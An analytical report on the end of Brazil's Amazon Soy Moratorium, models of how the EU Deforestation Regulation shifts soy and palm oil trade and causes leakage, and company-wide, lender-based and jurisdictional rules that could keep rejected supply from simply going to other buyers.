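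ABIOVE, the association of grain traders and soy processors, told the state of Mato Grosso that it and many of its members were leaving the Soy Moratorium, as Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026) reported on 5 January. All About Feed's *Grain traders abandon Soy Moratorium as tax incentives end* counted 20 departing institutions. Cargill, Bunge, ADM, Louis Dreyfus, COFCO and Amaggi were among those that left.

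The Supreme Court ruled on 12 August 2026 that the moratorium does not violate the constitution, and it ordered an end to the court and administrative cases that challenged its validity. But it upheld the parts of the Mato Grosso and Rondônia laws that restrict tax incentives and land grants, according to Macia (2026), in *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições*. Dino argued that companies may buy soy from whomever they like, and that states may likewise decide which companies to subsidise.

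Four justices joined Dino. Edson Fachin, the court's president, agreed that the pact was valid but thought it unconstitutional to use taxes to penalise companies for protecting the environment. Three others would have left the pact's validity to CADE. The court also held that a state must wait until the following year, or at least 90 days, depending on the case, before applying the restrictions. CADE closed its investigation later in August, according to MLex's *Brazil’s CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026).

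Traders are therefore free to revive the moratorium, but those that rejoin can lose their tax breaks. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling and referred to the pact in the past tense (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*). The Mato Grosso growers' association promised to fight any agreement that recreated the old restrictions.

The state laws may also hurt Brazil's trade with the United States. Rausch and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Trade Representative cited the Mato Grosso law in a decision supporting a 25 percent tariff on Brazil. US officials reasoned that punishing companies for avoiding deforestation gave Brazilian producers an unfair advantage.

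### The forecast of 1.4 million extra hectares

Rausch and colleagues estimate that ending the moratorium will lead to 1.4 million hectares (±0.67 million) more deforestation over ten years than continuing it would. This equals about 17 percent of the forest area that the Brazilian Amazon lost in the past decade. They based the projection on Heilmayr and colleagues' estimate of how much the moratorium had lowered deforestation rates.

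The projection largely assumes that ending the pact will reverse the effect of adopting it. It could be too high if the EUDR or the traders' own pledges now deter some of the clearing. According to NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry’s exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*, an official at Brazil's Environment Ministry questioned whether a separate forecast, of up to 30 percent more Amazon deforestation by 2045, had considered those factors. The 1.4 million figure could also be too low because it leaves out the region's growing biofuel industry. Eduardo Vanin, a soy market analyst, told DW to expect 150,000 more hectares of soy in Mato Grosso but no dramatic jump in deforestation.

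The researchers have ties to one side of the dispute. WWF's Swiss branch helped to fund the work. WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil sat on the group that ran the moratorium and took part in the court case to defend it.

Existing soy farmers have little to gain from the pact's collapse. Their farms contain only about 60,000 hectares of forest that they could legally clear, and they already had 1.7 million hectares of eligible cleared land to expand onto. Rausch and colleagues are more worried about speculators. About 28.7 million hectares of soy-suitable public forest have no legally defined use or protection, which makes them attractive to land grabbers. Another 9.1 million hectares on private properties can be legally cleared.

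### How European buyers responded

In January 2026, Tesco, Sainsbury's, Asda and other retailers sent the traders an open letter asking for new arrangements to keep soy free of deforestation, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading European retailers send open letter to the major traders of soy* (2026). DW reported that 14 large European buyers, including Lidl and Aldi, would stop buying soy products unless the products' supply chains remained fully traceable.

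The traders could satisfy such a demand by sorting their soy. The retailers also wanted to keep the core of the shared rule, but they buy too little of Brazil's soy to impose it. Mighty Earth's *Global coalition ups pressure to save Amazon Soy Moratorium* describes another letter, in which ten campaign groups asked animal feed companies and retailers to uphold the pact's criteria.

The European companies Carrefour and Danone have said in reports under France's due diligence law that they aim to buy less Brazilian soy. Switching to American soy would have the same weakness as any boycott of a single country.

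### Whether traders now keep Europe's soy separate

The companies that left the pact still have their own rules. ADM, Bunge, Cargill, Louis Dreyfus, Amaggi and COFCO have pledged to end deforestation throughout their supply chains from 2025 or 2026, according to a Reuters analysis republished by Air Freight News. As written, these pledges apply to all customers. But the cutoff dates vary by company from 2020 to 2025, and the tracking is less open than under the moratorium.

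A later cutoff date makes non-compliant soy compliant without any change on the farm. Cargill had already moved its Amazon cutoff from 2008 to 2020, the year the EU uses. Under the new date, 99.3 percent of its soy counts as deforestation-free, compared with 94 percent under the old one. Landowners who cleared forest for cattle in 2012 and waited can now sell soy to Cargill. Rausch and colleagues warn that moving the date once could lead others to expect another amnesty.

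Traders have tested whether they can meet the EU's rules. Amaggi and Cargill have made pilot shipments to Europe, and VISEC, an Argentine traceability scheme, supported three more in 2024, to Spain, Ireland and France. Tiago Reis of WWF-Brazil told Mongabay in 2025 that the companies said they were fully prepared, and that some had objected to another postponement because they had already spent the money to prepare.

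A pilot shipment proves only that a company can document one cargo. There is no public confirmation that any of the big traders keeps a separate stream for Europe. When Mongabay asked five of them about their preparations, ADM, Bunge and Amaggi declined to comment beyond their published reports, and Cargill and COFCO did not reply.

Their published figures suggest that a separate stream could be simple to arrange. Amaggi reports that 98.8 percent of its soy from the Amazon and the Cerrado comes from land not cleared since 2020. Bunge reports 97 percent for the soy it buys directly in its priority regions of South America. If these figures are right, the companies would only have to keep a small remainder out of the silos that serve Europe. Bunge's figure, however, leaves out soy bought through intermediaries, whose origin is harder to trace. Trase's data for 2022 also show that the big traders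 had high exposure to clearing outside the Amazon, especially in the Cerrado. Trase's method may explain part of the gap, because it assigns the local average to every buyer in a municipality, even a buyer that used only the oldest farms there.

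## How much of the benefit is lost when supply moves elsewhere

Even if we could prove that traders keep separate soy for Europe, we would not know how much forest a rule like the EUDR saves. Researchers have estimated this by simulating world trade and land use with and without such rules. Some studies find almost no effect and others a reduction of two-thirds, largely because they measure different things.

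### Rerouting, displacement and net change

People debating these rules often confuse three quantities: the volume of goods exporters reroute to other buyers, the amount of production that moves to other land, and the net change in deforestation.

Suppose a European rule leads exporters to send 40,000 tonnes of soy to China instead of Europe. It also persuades landowners in Mato Grosso not to clear 1,000 hectares of forest for soy. The missing crop pushes up the price, so farmers elsewhere plant 900 more hectares, 400 on newly cleared forest and 500 on old pasture. The rule therefore saves a net 600 hectares of forest. Leakage is 40 percent, which is the 400 hectares cleared elsewhere divided by the 1,000 spared in Mato Grosso. The rerouted soy and the planting on old pasture don't count as leakage because neither involves clearing more forest.

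Bastos Lima and colleagues count harm as leakage only if the policy caused it and it is the kind of harm the policy was meant to reduce. Moving soy onto old pasture is therefore not leakage from a forest policy. Nor is it leakage if American farmers plough up prairie to replace Brazilian soy, although that does real damage.

Leakage can happen directly, when a company or farmer bound by the rule moves to land outside it, or through prices, when other producers respond. Land prices matter as well as crop prices, because a ban on clearing makes existing farmland more valuable, which gives its owner more money to expand on the frontier. The elasticity formula for buyers who give up a commodity shows how much output remains, but estimating where it is grown requires a model that includes land.

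### Where displaced soy would grow

*Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) used GTAP-AEZ, a model of the whole economy that adjusts prices until supply equals demand in every market. The model divided the world into 11 regions, and split Brazil further into the Amazon, the Cerrado and the rest of the country.

The researchers first simulated the years 2011 to 2016 with no restrictions on forest clearing in Brazil. They then repeated the simulation, assuming that farmers could not turn any forest into farmland in municipalities where companies bound by a rule bought at least 75 percent of soy exports. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the rule.

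They repeated this for five groups of companies. The table gives areas in thousands of hectares over the whole period, and every row includes the moratorium.

| Companies bound by a rule | Clearing avoided where the rule applied | Leakage within Brazil | Leakage abroad | Net global saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Amazon Soy Moratorium | 409 | 53% | 3.3% | 180 |
| Also companies with global no-deforestation pledges | 576 | 47% | 3.0% | 288 |
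| Also all exporters to the EU | 739 | 43% | 2.9% | 398 |
| Also all exporters to China | 751 | 43% | 2.9% | 408 |
| Also all exporters to the EU or China | 765 | 43% | 2.9% | 417 |

The paper's abstract reports leakage within Brazil of 43 to 50 percent, slightly below the main result for the moratorium. In the main result, farmers cleared an extra 104,000 hectares in parts of the Amazon that the moratorium didn't cover, 67,000 in the Cerrado and 44,000 in the rest of the country. Leakage was high because the restrictions covered only a tenth of Brazil's forest. Even the broadest rule covered only 16 percent of the forest, although it covered 55 percent of soy land.

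Very little clearing moved abroad. When Brazil grows less soy, the shortage appears mainly in China, where Brazil's main competitor is the United States. Bolivia and Paraguay sold mostly to the EU, so the shortage gave their farmers little reason to expand. In the simulation, American farmers fill most of the gap by planting soy on existing farmland, and clear fewer than 150 hectares of forest. Villoria and colleagues warn that prairies and wetlands could still be damaged, and that the result would be different for palm oil. Oil palm grows mostly in climates that also support tropical rainforest, so production that moves to another country is much more likely to replace forest there.

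### What a 9 percent cut would require

If every company that exported Brazilian soy to the EU or China had stopped buying from newly cleared land, Brazil would have lost about 9 percent less forest, after accounting for leakage. That is about 2 percent of global deforestation, because Brazil accounted for a little under a quarter of the world total. The reduction is limited partly because soy directly replaced only about a sixth of the forest Brazil lost in those years.

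The moratorium was already in force, and on its own it reduced Brazilian deforestation by 4 percent in the simulation. The importers' rules would have added about five percentage points, bringing the total to 9 percent. Most big traders have now left the moratorium, so Brazil can't count on the first four points.

In the table, a European rule alone does nearly as well as a European and a Chinese rule together, even though the EU's share of Brazil's soybean exports had fallen to 9 percent by 2017 and China's had risen to 82 percent. This is because most exporters sold to both, and the researchers assumed that a company selling to Europe would apply the European rule to everything it bought. Under that assumption, a trader that shipped a tenth of its soy to Rotterdam and the rest to Shanghai would stop buying any soy from newly cleared land.

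Villoria and colleagues defend this assumption by citing the cost of separate tracing and handling, and the trouble companies have had keeping genetically modified soy apart from conventional soy. They also acknowledge that traders might split their supply or leave the European market, which would shrink the benefit. Splitting now looks easier than they assumed, because the EUDR requires segregation anyway and traders say that nearly all their soy already qualifies.

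If the 75 percent threshold had been applied only to soy bound for Europe, instead of to everything bought by companies that sell there, presumably very few municipalities would have reached it, and nearly all the extra saving from the European rule would have disappeared. The 9 percent is therefore an estimate for company-wide rules, and the EUDR is not company-wide.

The estimate may overstate the benefit of even a company-wide rule. The simulation assumed an end to all conversion of forest to farmland in the covered municipalities, but a soy trader's policy can't stop a rancher from clearing forest for cattle.

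### Four simulations of the EUDR

Four other studies have modelled the EUDR or something close to it. *Costly Regulation, Minimal Results* (Sharma and Villoria, 2025) applied a gravity model to soy trade among 90 countries. *Deforestation-free trade* (Zamani and Pelikan, 2026), from Germany's Thünen Institute, used MAGNET, an extension of the GTAP model, to compare an EU rule with one that all importing countries apply. *Understanding the Effects of the EUDR on Global Trade* (Gong, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used GLOBIOM, which models farming, forestry and bioenergy in detail but leaves out the rest of the economy. *Expanding the toolkit* (Croft, Vrijhoeven and colleagues, 2026), from Trase and the Stockholm Environment Institute, estimated how far the law would reduce the EU's deforestation footprint, meaning the clearing associated with what Europeans consume.

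| Study | Assumed cost of compliance | What happens to goods Europe doesn't buy | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Villoria | Equal to a 6% tariff, or the EU closed to Brazil, Argentina and Paraguay | Exporters sell them elsewhere, and total output can't change | With the EU closed, Brazil sells China 12% more soybeans |
| Zamani and Pelikan | Equal to a tariff of up to 150%, or 2–60% averaged over each sector | Exporters sell them elsewhere or produce less | Vegetable oil output in high-risk countries falls 4% under an EU rule on all origins, and 42% under a global rule on high-risk countries |
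| Gong and colleagues | Trade costs on exports to the EU rise by 25–200% | Exporters sell them elsewhere or produce less | Up to 1.5 million hectares more forest at first, with the gain fading by 2040–2050 |
| Croft and colleagues | None | The model doesn't track them | The EU's footprint falls by 22%, 32% or 68% |

Sharma and Villoria chose a 6 percent cost increase as a middle value. The European Commission's cost estimates for soy imply that European spending on imports would rise by 0.3 to 4.3 percent, while the European feed manufacturers' association expects compliant soy meal to cost 5 to 10 percent more. At 6 percent, trade patterns barely change. If the three South American countries cannot sell soy to the EU, US soybean exports to the EU nearly triple and European soybean prices rise by more than half, while China buys the soy that Europe no longer imports.

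Total exports from South America hardly change, but that result follows from the study's assumption that every country's output is fixed. The study shows how easily the extra soy could be rerouted to China, not how much land farmers would clear afterwards. Growers in the three countries receive lower prices for soybeans, which might lead them to plant less over several years.

Zamani and Pelikan allow production to change in their model. They had no data on the cost of complying with the EUDR, so they used the World Bank's highest estimate for comparable products under the EU Timber Regulation, and they describe their results as an upper bound. Even with that high estimate, an EU rule on goods from every country reduces oilseed output in high-risk countries by only 0.5 percent. If all importing countries restrict goods from the high-risk countries, oilseed output there falls by 23 percent.

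The effect on forests is harder to interpret. Under the EU rule, unmanaged forest grows by 1.0 million hectares worldwide while managed forest shrinks by 1.7 million, so total forest falls slightly. Under the global rule, unmanaged forest grows by 14.5 million hectares and managed forest shrinks by 18.1 million, as farmers in North America and elsewhere plant more crops. Much of the gain in unmanaged forest is land that owners stop managing for timber because it earns less, not forest saved from clearing. *Beyond Borders*, apparently an earlier draft of the study, counted only managed forest and reported that a global rule would reduce it by 40 million hectares in high-risk countries, a figure readers could easily mistake for a reduction in deforestation.

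The percentage increases in Gong and colleagues' study apply to trade costs, such as transport and tariffs, not to the price of the goods. If those costs are a tenth of the price, a 200 percent increase makes the goods 20 percent more expensive to import. At that level, the early gain of 1.5 million hectares is about 0.04 percent of the world's forest, and most of the gain is in East Africa and Southeast Asia. With smaller increases, the world has slightly less forest in 2050 than it would without the rule, which the researchers interpret as a sign of farmland expanding elsewhere. Some of the largest changes in the results involve sugarcane, which the EUDR doesn't cover.

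Croft and colleagues started from a deforestation footprint of about 162,000 hectares in 2022, almost half of it linked to cattle, and assumed that the law would remove some share of it. In their low scenario, which they consider the most realistic, enforcement is 20 percent effective in the weakest member states and up to 80 percent in the strongest. In the middle scenario, enforcement is fully effective for medium- and high-risk countries. The high scenario adds low-risk countries and more processed goods, and assumes that where Europe buys a large share of a country's output, all of that country's production becomes deforestation-free.

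In the low and middle scenarios, Europe's footprint would fall by the same 22 or 32 percent if exporters merely sorted their goods and sent those linked to forest clearing to other buyers. Croft and colleagues mention this possibility but leave leakage out of their calculation. Zantow (2026) suggests in *How the EU Deforestation Policy Could Reduce Forest Loss Around the World* (World Resources Institute) that the law could reduce forest loss by targeting the goods and countries most closely linked to the EU's footprint. That depends on producers clearing less forest, which a smaller EU footprint doesn't prove.

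### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different quantities. Villoria worked on two of the studies, which reach different conclusions that could both be right. One assumes that traders change all their purchases, and finds that a European rule could help to cut Brazilian deforestation. The other holds production fixed and tracks the soy to its new buyers, and it predicts "minimal results".

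The more serious problem is that none of the models tracks both the compliant goods that go to the strict market and the noncompliant goods that go elsewhere. Sharma and Villoria, Zamani and Pelikan, and Gong and colleagues distinguish goods by where they come from, not by whether the farm was recently cleared. In their simulations, soy from a 40-year-old Brazilian field faces the same barrier as soy from land cleared last year, so European buyers turn to American soy or European rapeseed. In reality, they could keep buying from Brazil and ask for soy from the older field. Sharma and Villoria cite an estimate that about 95 percent of soy from the Amazon and the Cerrado was deforestation-free in 2020.

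These models may therefore overestimate how much trade will shift between countries, but sorting within Brazil would protect no more forest than such a shift would. For soy, the EUDR alone would most likely have a small effect on forests, unless traders apply the European test to everything they buy.

Less of the benefit may be lost for cocoa and coffee, because the EU buys a larger share of their world supply and its demand is therefore more likely to exceed the compliant supply in a producing country. None of the four studies estimates how much forest this would save. Croft and colleagues assume a benefit in their high scenario, and GLOBIOM includes neither crop.

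### What producer countries have done so far

Models can also leave out changes in how governments run their farm sectors. The European Forest Institute's *Assessment of producer-country early responses to the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) describes eight cases from before the law applied: cocoa in Cameroon and Ghana, coffee in Colombia, Ethiopia and Laos, palm oil in Malaysia, rubber in Thailand and wood in Indonesia.

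Thailand, Malaysia, Ethiopia and Colombia set up official committees or task forces to prepare. All eight countries checked their own laws for gaps against the EU's legality requirements. Thailand has mapped about 1.98 million of an estimated 2.2 million registered rubber plots. Ghana has a national register of cocoa farms and plans to give buyers reports based on its traceability system. Malaysia now requires dealers in oil palm fruit to be certified, and plans a single national system for data on certification, location and sales.

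Several of these systems also cover farms whose crops don't go to Europe, which could bring benefits beyond EU trade. A government that knows the boundaries of every farm can find illegal clearing on any of them, and a Chinese or Indian buyer that later wanted proof of origin could get it cheaply. But the same maps make it easier to sort goods bound for the EU from the rest. Thailand's rubber sector and Indonesia's wood sector are testing separate supply chains that handle only EU-bound goods.

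So far the institute reports preparations, namely committees, maps and legal reviews, but no fall in deforestation that it attributes to the EUDR. Some of the work also had other causes. Cameroon's project to map more than 300,000 farms began before the EUDR preparations, though these helped to keep it going. The institute studied countries where it was already working, which it says biases its sample towards places with active outside support. Five of the eight cases concern cocoa or coffee and none concerns soy, so the sample provides little evidence about commodities bought mainly by China.

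Better evidence would be a case where a traceability system led buyers to refuse a crop from newly cleared land, no other buyer took it, and nearby farmers cleared less as a result. Malaysia's experience points to a different risk, that exporters exclude smallholders who have cleared no land. Independent mills that buy mainly from smallholders have reportedly had more trouble preparing, and they supply only a small share of the country's exports to the EU, so exporters could leave these mills out of European shipments without losing much business.

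### How to tell sorting from improvement

Comparing the forest clearing linked to Europe's palm oil imports with the clearing linked to Asia's was a useful test. Once the EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR) applies, a similar comparison could show how much of any improvement in Europe's imports comes from sorting, where suppliers send compliant goods to Europe and the rest elsewhere.

Let *E* be the tonnes a country sells to Europe and *R* the tonnes it sells to everyone else, including its own consumers. If both stay the same, the part of Europe's improvement that comes from sorting is:

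***R* × (rise in the non-compliant share elsewhere) / *E* × (fall in the non-compliant share in Europe)**

In the earlier soy example, the demanding buyers' 3 non-compliant units all went to the other buyers, which raised the non-compliant share of those buyers' 85 units from 20 to 23.5 percent. Sorting explained the whole change. If the share had risen only to 22 percent, the other buyers would have received 1.7 of the 3 units. Sorting would then explain 57 percent of the improvement, and the remaining 1.3 units would no longer be in the supply. If the share elsewhere falls, production has become cleaner overall, and sorting can't be the main explanation.

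The calculation needs data that nobody yet collects for most commodities. Importers' filings under the EUDR will give the coordinates of plots that supply Europe, but not of plots that supply China or the domestic market. Trase covers every destination, but traces supply only to the municipality. A national register could fill the gap if it recorded the buyer as well as the farm. Researchers could then check whether the plots now supplying Europe used to supply China, and whether the farms that replaced them as suppliers to China had recently cleared forest.

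Even a real fall in non-compliant output might have another cause, such as stricter policing or a low crop price. Researchers can check this by comparing districts that used to sell a lot to Europe with similar districts that sold little. If the EUDR works, clearing should fall more in the districts that depended on Europe. The comparison should start from a year before 2023, because some exporters began to prepare as soon as the EU adopted the law. It should also include the country's total deforestation, since farmers who move from the Europe-dependent districts to the others would make the law look effective without saving any forest.

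## What keeps rejected supply from finding another buyer

An import rule such as the EUDR applies to a shipment, so an exporter can avoid it by sending the shipment elsewhere. Other rules apply to the company that grew or traded the goods, to the land they came from, or to the loan that paid for clearing it. Campaigners have also tried to persuade less demanding buyers to adopt the stricter standard.

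### Duties on a member's uncertified plantations

A grower that joins the RSPO takes on duties for everything it owns. Under RSPO (2020), it must certify all its estates and mills within five years of joining, and any it acquires later within three years. Its certification plan must include companies in which it holds only a minority stake. It may not replace primary forest, or other forest of high conservation or carbon value, on its uncertified estates. If it does so and fails to deal with the breach, auditors can suspend the certificates of its other estates.

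The RSPO's rules cover a grower's uncertified estates as well as its certified ones. Suppose a grower supplies Germany from a certified estate and Pakistan from an uncertified one. Clearing forest on the uncertified estate puts the German sales at risk.

Members can ask the RSPO secretariat for more time to meet the deadlines. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *The RSPO's Rules on Deforestation, Legality and Traceability* (2025) also describes ways around the ban on clearing. A company can clear forest before joining and then compensate for the loss, for example by paying towards a protected area. It can also leave a cleared part of its land out of the certificate, even if that part supplies the certified mill.

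By March 2025, the RSPO was requiring 129 of its 165 grower members to submit compensation proposals for land cleared without the proper assessment. The agency concludes that more than three-quarters of these members had broken the rules. But the procedure also covers clearing by previous owners, so fewer members may have cleared forest themselves. A more damaging review, which the RSPO commissioned in 2020, found over a million hectares of non-compliant clearing and, in 98 percent of cases, no evidence that compensation had started on the ground.

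The RSPO's main sanction is withdrawing a certificate or membership, which costs a grower only what it earns from being certified. A grower that sells 30,000 tonnes of certified oil at a premium of $10 a tonne would lose $300,000 a year, plus any customers who refuse to deal with non-members. If a new plantation on forest land would earn more than that, the threat won't deter the grower. The threat is weakest against growers that sell mainly to India and China. Enforcement can also be slow. Just Food described the handling of complaints against the palm oil unit of Indofood, an Indonesian food company, as protracted.

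FSC has a similar rule for timber and paper. Its *Policy for Association* (2023) commits a certified company and its whole corporate group to avoid six activities, including illegal logging, in both certified and uncertified operations. If a company breaks the policy, a panel can attach conditions to its association with FSC or recommend ending it, and FSC's board makes the final decision. The policy is narrower than the RSPO's rules because it does not require a company to certify its remaining forests.

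FSC cut ties with the Indonesian pulp and paper groups APP in 2007 and APRIL in 2013. Both stayed in business, so they evidently had enough customers who didn't need the label. But both later sought to restore ties, which suggests they still valued it. FSC has since suspended its agreement with APRIL and APP's process for remedying past harm, according to announcements listed by Earthsight, a British investigative group.

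### The EU's due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive legally requires companies within its scope to look for harm to people and the environment in their own operations, subsidiaries and supply chains, and to take appropriate measures to prevent it (EUR-Lex, *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, consolidated text, 2026). The duty applies wherever the goods are sold, so a covered trader that buys soy on the Cerrado frontier for China would have to examine those farms too.

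Campaigners have used a similar French law of 2017 to challenge sales outside Europe, which no European import rule could cover. They sued the supermarket company Casino in a French court over beef that its Brazilian subsidiary sold in Brazil and that allegedly came from illegally deforested land, Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor report. But the law has been less effective in routine use. Companies with Brazilian soy in their supply chains have mostly reported voluntary measures they were already taking.

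The EU has amended the directive twice before it applies to anyone. A 2025 amendment postponed it by a year, and a 2026 amendment postponed it again and raised the size thresholds. The table takes its thresholds and deadlines from the text on EUR-Lex and from *Omnibus I package*, a summary by the law firm Eubelius. The counts of corporate groups come from SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies. The earlier count appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *SOMO launches CSDDD Datahub on which companies fall within the law's scope*, and the later one in SOMO's *Updated Datahub shows 1,400 corporate groups covered by weakened CSDDD*.

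| | Original directive (2024) | After both amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies: employees | More than 1,000 | More than 5,000 |
| EU companies: worldwide turnover | More than €450 million | More than €1.5 billion |
| Non-EU companies: turnover in the EU | More than €450 million | More than €1.5 billion |
| Deadline for national laws | 26 July 2026 | 26 July 2028 |
| Corporate groups covered | 4,280 | 1,447 |

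The directive covers EU companies only if they exceed both the employee and the turnover threshold. Companies must comply from 26 July 2029. The 2026 amendment also dropped EU-wide civil liability and capped fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to CSR in Deutschland's *Omnibus 1 Directive comes into force*. About a third of the corporate groups still covered are headquartered outside the EU, so the directive can bind foreign traders with large European sales. But it never covered Indian refiners or Chinese soy crushers with little business in Europe.

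The directive's test for deforestation is also much looser than the EUDR's, and it has no cutoff date. Clearing counts if it causes serious damage, for example by substantially impairing food production or denying people safe drinking water, or if it unlawfully takes land that people live from. A farmer who legally clears 50 hectares for soy might do neither. If a supplier causes harm and won't stop, the company has to suspend purchases only as a last resort. It can keep buying without penalty as long as an improvement plan has a reasonable chance of success. The EU's precise test therefore covers only its own market, while the law that covers everything a large company buys leaves much more to judgement.

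A few companies have gone further than either law requires. Despite the postponement, Michelin decided to apply the EUDR's test from January 2025 to all the natural rubber it uses worldwide, according to *The EU Deforestation Regulation Is Already Delivering Results*, Sotirov's policy brief for the campaign group Environmental Action Germany.

### Selling the estate or using an affiliate

A company can avoid a company-wide rule by selling the land. Suppose an RSPO member owns an estate with 2,000 hectares of forest that would make good plantation. The member is not allowed to clear the forest, but a company outside the RSPO could, so the estate is worth more to that company. If the member sells, its record improves even though the buyer clears the forest.

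The member may even be able to keep buying the fruit. A mill certified under mass balance can take fruit from outside growers, and the RSPO doesn't require those growers' land to be free of deforestation, as the Environmental Investigation Agency points out. If the mill's owner has an NDPE policy, that policy should rule out such purchases. The seller could prevent the clearing by making the buyer promise to protect the forest, but would presumably get a lower price for the estate.

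An affiliate can serve the same purpose without a sale. Amaggi and Louis Dreyfus own ALZ Grãos jointly with a Japanese partner. *No zero, just deforestation* (2026), an assessment by the Brazilian consumer association Idec and the campaign group Mighty Earth, ranked ALZ last of seven soy traders. ALZ didn't answer the questionnaire, so its ranking rests on public documents. It was also the only one of the seven that had never signed the Amazon Soy Moratorium, though the moratorium would not have covered its soy from the Cerrado.

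The due diligence directive might not cover such a venture through its owners. It covers subsidiaries that a company controls, and if three partners each hold a third, perhaps none of them controls the venture. An owner would have to check the venture as a supplier if it bought soy from it, but might have no duty to do so if it only collected dividends. The RSPO's rule on minority stakes is stricter.

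Companies near the size threshold can also avoid the directive by selling part of their business. A non-EU group with €1.6 billion of European sales could sell a business that makes €200 million of those sales and leave the directive's scope after two years. The European Commission must report by July 2031 on whether companies are circumventing the law and whether it should cover smaller companies and other forms of cooperation between firms.

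### Deforestation-free orders from China and India

Ownership would matter less if the buyers who take rejected goods applied the same test. China has started to do this with soy. In November 2023 the state-owned trader COFCO agreed to supply Modern Farming, a Chinese dairy company, with 50,000 tonnes of Brazilian soy from land free of deforestation and conversion. That is less than 0.1 percent of the soy China buys from Brazil in a year, so it is best seen as a pilot.

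Certified palm oil is closer to routine trade in China than in India. In 2018 WWF and the RSPO helped set up an industry alliance for sustainable palm oil in China and a similar coalition in India. Demand for certified oil has since grown much faster in China, so an alliance alone evidently can't create demand.

Official standards have made less progress. China has a law against illegal timber but no policy framework on deforestation and no coordinated position on the EUDR, according to Sotirov. China's wood and paper companies are the best prepared for the EUDR because they sell about €7.1 billion a year to Europe. Some tyre makers are also adopting certification and tracing their rubber. These preparations mainly serve exports, so they needn't change what the companies sell in China.

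Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor consider it unlikely that China and other Asian importers will adopt Europe's standards in time to prevent much deforestation. They cite China's need for Brazilian soy and a widespread view in developing countries that the EU lectures its partners. Idec and Mighty Earth found that, of the traders they assessed, only COFCO publicly reaffirmed its support for the moratorium in early 2025, but it left with the others a year later.

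Exporters may adopt a single standard before Asian buyers ask for one. About 30,000 Argentine soy producers, roughly half the total, belong to VISEC, the traceability scheme that took part in the trial shipments to Europe. Sotirov reports that they have committed to supply deforestation-free soy to Asia as well, because separate silos and plants would cost too much. This fits Bradford's account, in which one standard is cheaper than two. But this is only a commitment, and Sotirov was writing to defend the EUDR. The EU takes only 22 percent of Argentina's soy exports. If the producers outside VISEC grow close to half the crop, they could supply many of the buyers who don't ask for deforestation-free soy.

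Even if China adopted a strict standard, rejected soy could still be sold within Brazil. Going by Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor's figures, about 237,000 hectares of recently cleared land were used to grow soy that China bought in 2020. At a little over three tonnes per hectare, that land would produce roughly 750,000 tonnes, or 3 percent of the soy used in Brazil. If China refused this soy, Brazilian feed mills and biodiesel plants could in principle take it all, though some of it would have to travel a long way. A Chinese standard would do more to limit future clearing, because farmers on the frontier would have far fewer buyers for any additional soy.

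### One standard for a whole producing area

A producer country's own rules can cover goods that are never exported. Malaysia requires palm oil producers to meet a national standard, Malaysian Sustainable Palm Oil, and Indonesia has its own standard, Indonesian Sustainable Palm Oil. If a government enforces such a standard on every grower, no uncertified oil is left to divert.

But a government can also get every grower certified by setting an easy test. Malaysia has aligned its standard with the EUDR on legality and the cutoff date, although its data still lack boundaries for some larger plots, according to Sotirov. A joint EU–Indonesian assessment in 2024 found that Indonesia would have to change its definition of deforestation and its cutoff date. Until it does, oil from land that a company legally cleared of forest in 2022 could carry a national certificate and still fail the EU's test.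 Exporters could then sort certified oil as they sort uncertified oil.

Enforcement is a further problem, because a rule that everyone must obey does little if many companies already operate without basic permits. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that in 2024 the Indonesian government identified 537 palm oil companies operating on 2.5 million hectares without the required cultivation permit.

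Some governments are building systems that record goods wherever they are sold. Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa and coffee platform records all sales, and the authorities have given electronic identity cards to 855,000 of 993,000 registered farmers. Vietnam has told the European Commission that it will make all its coffee, rubber and timber exports comply with the EUDR, not just those going to Europe. Brazil plans a mandatory tracing platform for cattle from 2027. Sotirov counts these measures as early effects of the EU law, but they protect forests only if governments also stop the sale of goods that don't comply.

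Jurisdictional certification applies a private standard to a whole district or state instead of to each plantation. Nobody in the area can sell certified oil until everyone qualifies, so growers who comply have a reason to press their neighbours to do the same. Suppose ten growers would each gain $20 by clearing forest, $200 in all. If demanding buyers take 40 units from the district at a premium of $10, the district would lose $400 if the clearing ended its certification, so the other growers would gain by stopping the clearing or compensating the ten. If demanding buyers take only 5 units, the district would lose just $50, and the clearing goes ahead. The scheme works best where demanding buyers already purchase a lot from the district.

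A regional scheme also needs someone with authority over all the growers. The *7th JWG meeting minutes* (2020), from an RSPO working group, call a central governing body crucial. Spencer and Meulensteen point to Aceh in Indonesia and the Malaysian state of Sabah as evidence that a region can greatly reduce deforestation while raising palm oil production and smallholders' incomes. They credit combined work on farm yields, legality, traceability and forest protection, but don't compare these places with similar ones, so the effect of certification remains unknown. A successful scheme in Sabah also wouldn't prevent a company from clearing forest in another state.

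### Conditions on loans

A lender can affect everything a company sells, because a plantation needs money years before it has a crop to ship. If a bank refuses to lend to any company that clears forest, a company can't satisfy the bank just by sending compliant cargo to Europe. The moratorium's ban on financing also put pressure on producers in this way.

The best evidence comes from Brazil. In 2008 its central bank made rural credit in the Amazon conditional on proof of land title and environmental compliance. The economist Juliano Assunção and colleagues compared municipalities and found that the rule substantially reduced deforestation, mostly where cattle ranching was the main activity. The condition was unusually effective because farmers depended heavily on this government-supported credit. A private bank acting alone would have less influence.

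Companies can also find another lender. Suppose a clearing project returns 11 percent a year. A bank that would have charged 8 percent refuses to fund it, but another lends at 10 percent, so the project goes ahead with a smaller profit. The refusal stops the project only if every remaining lender charges more than 11 percent.

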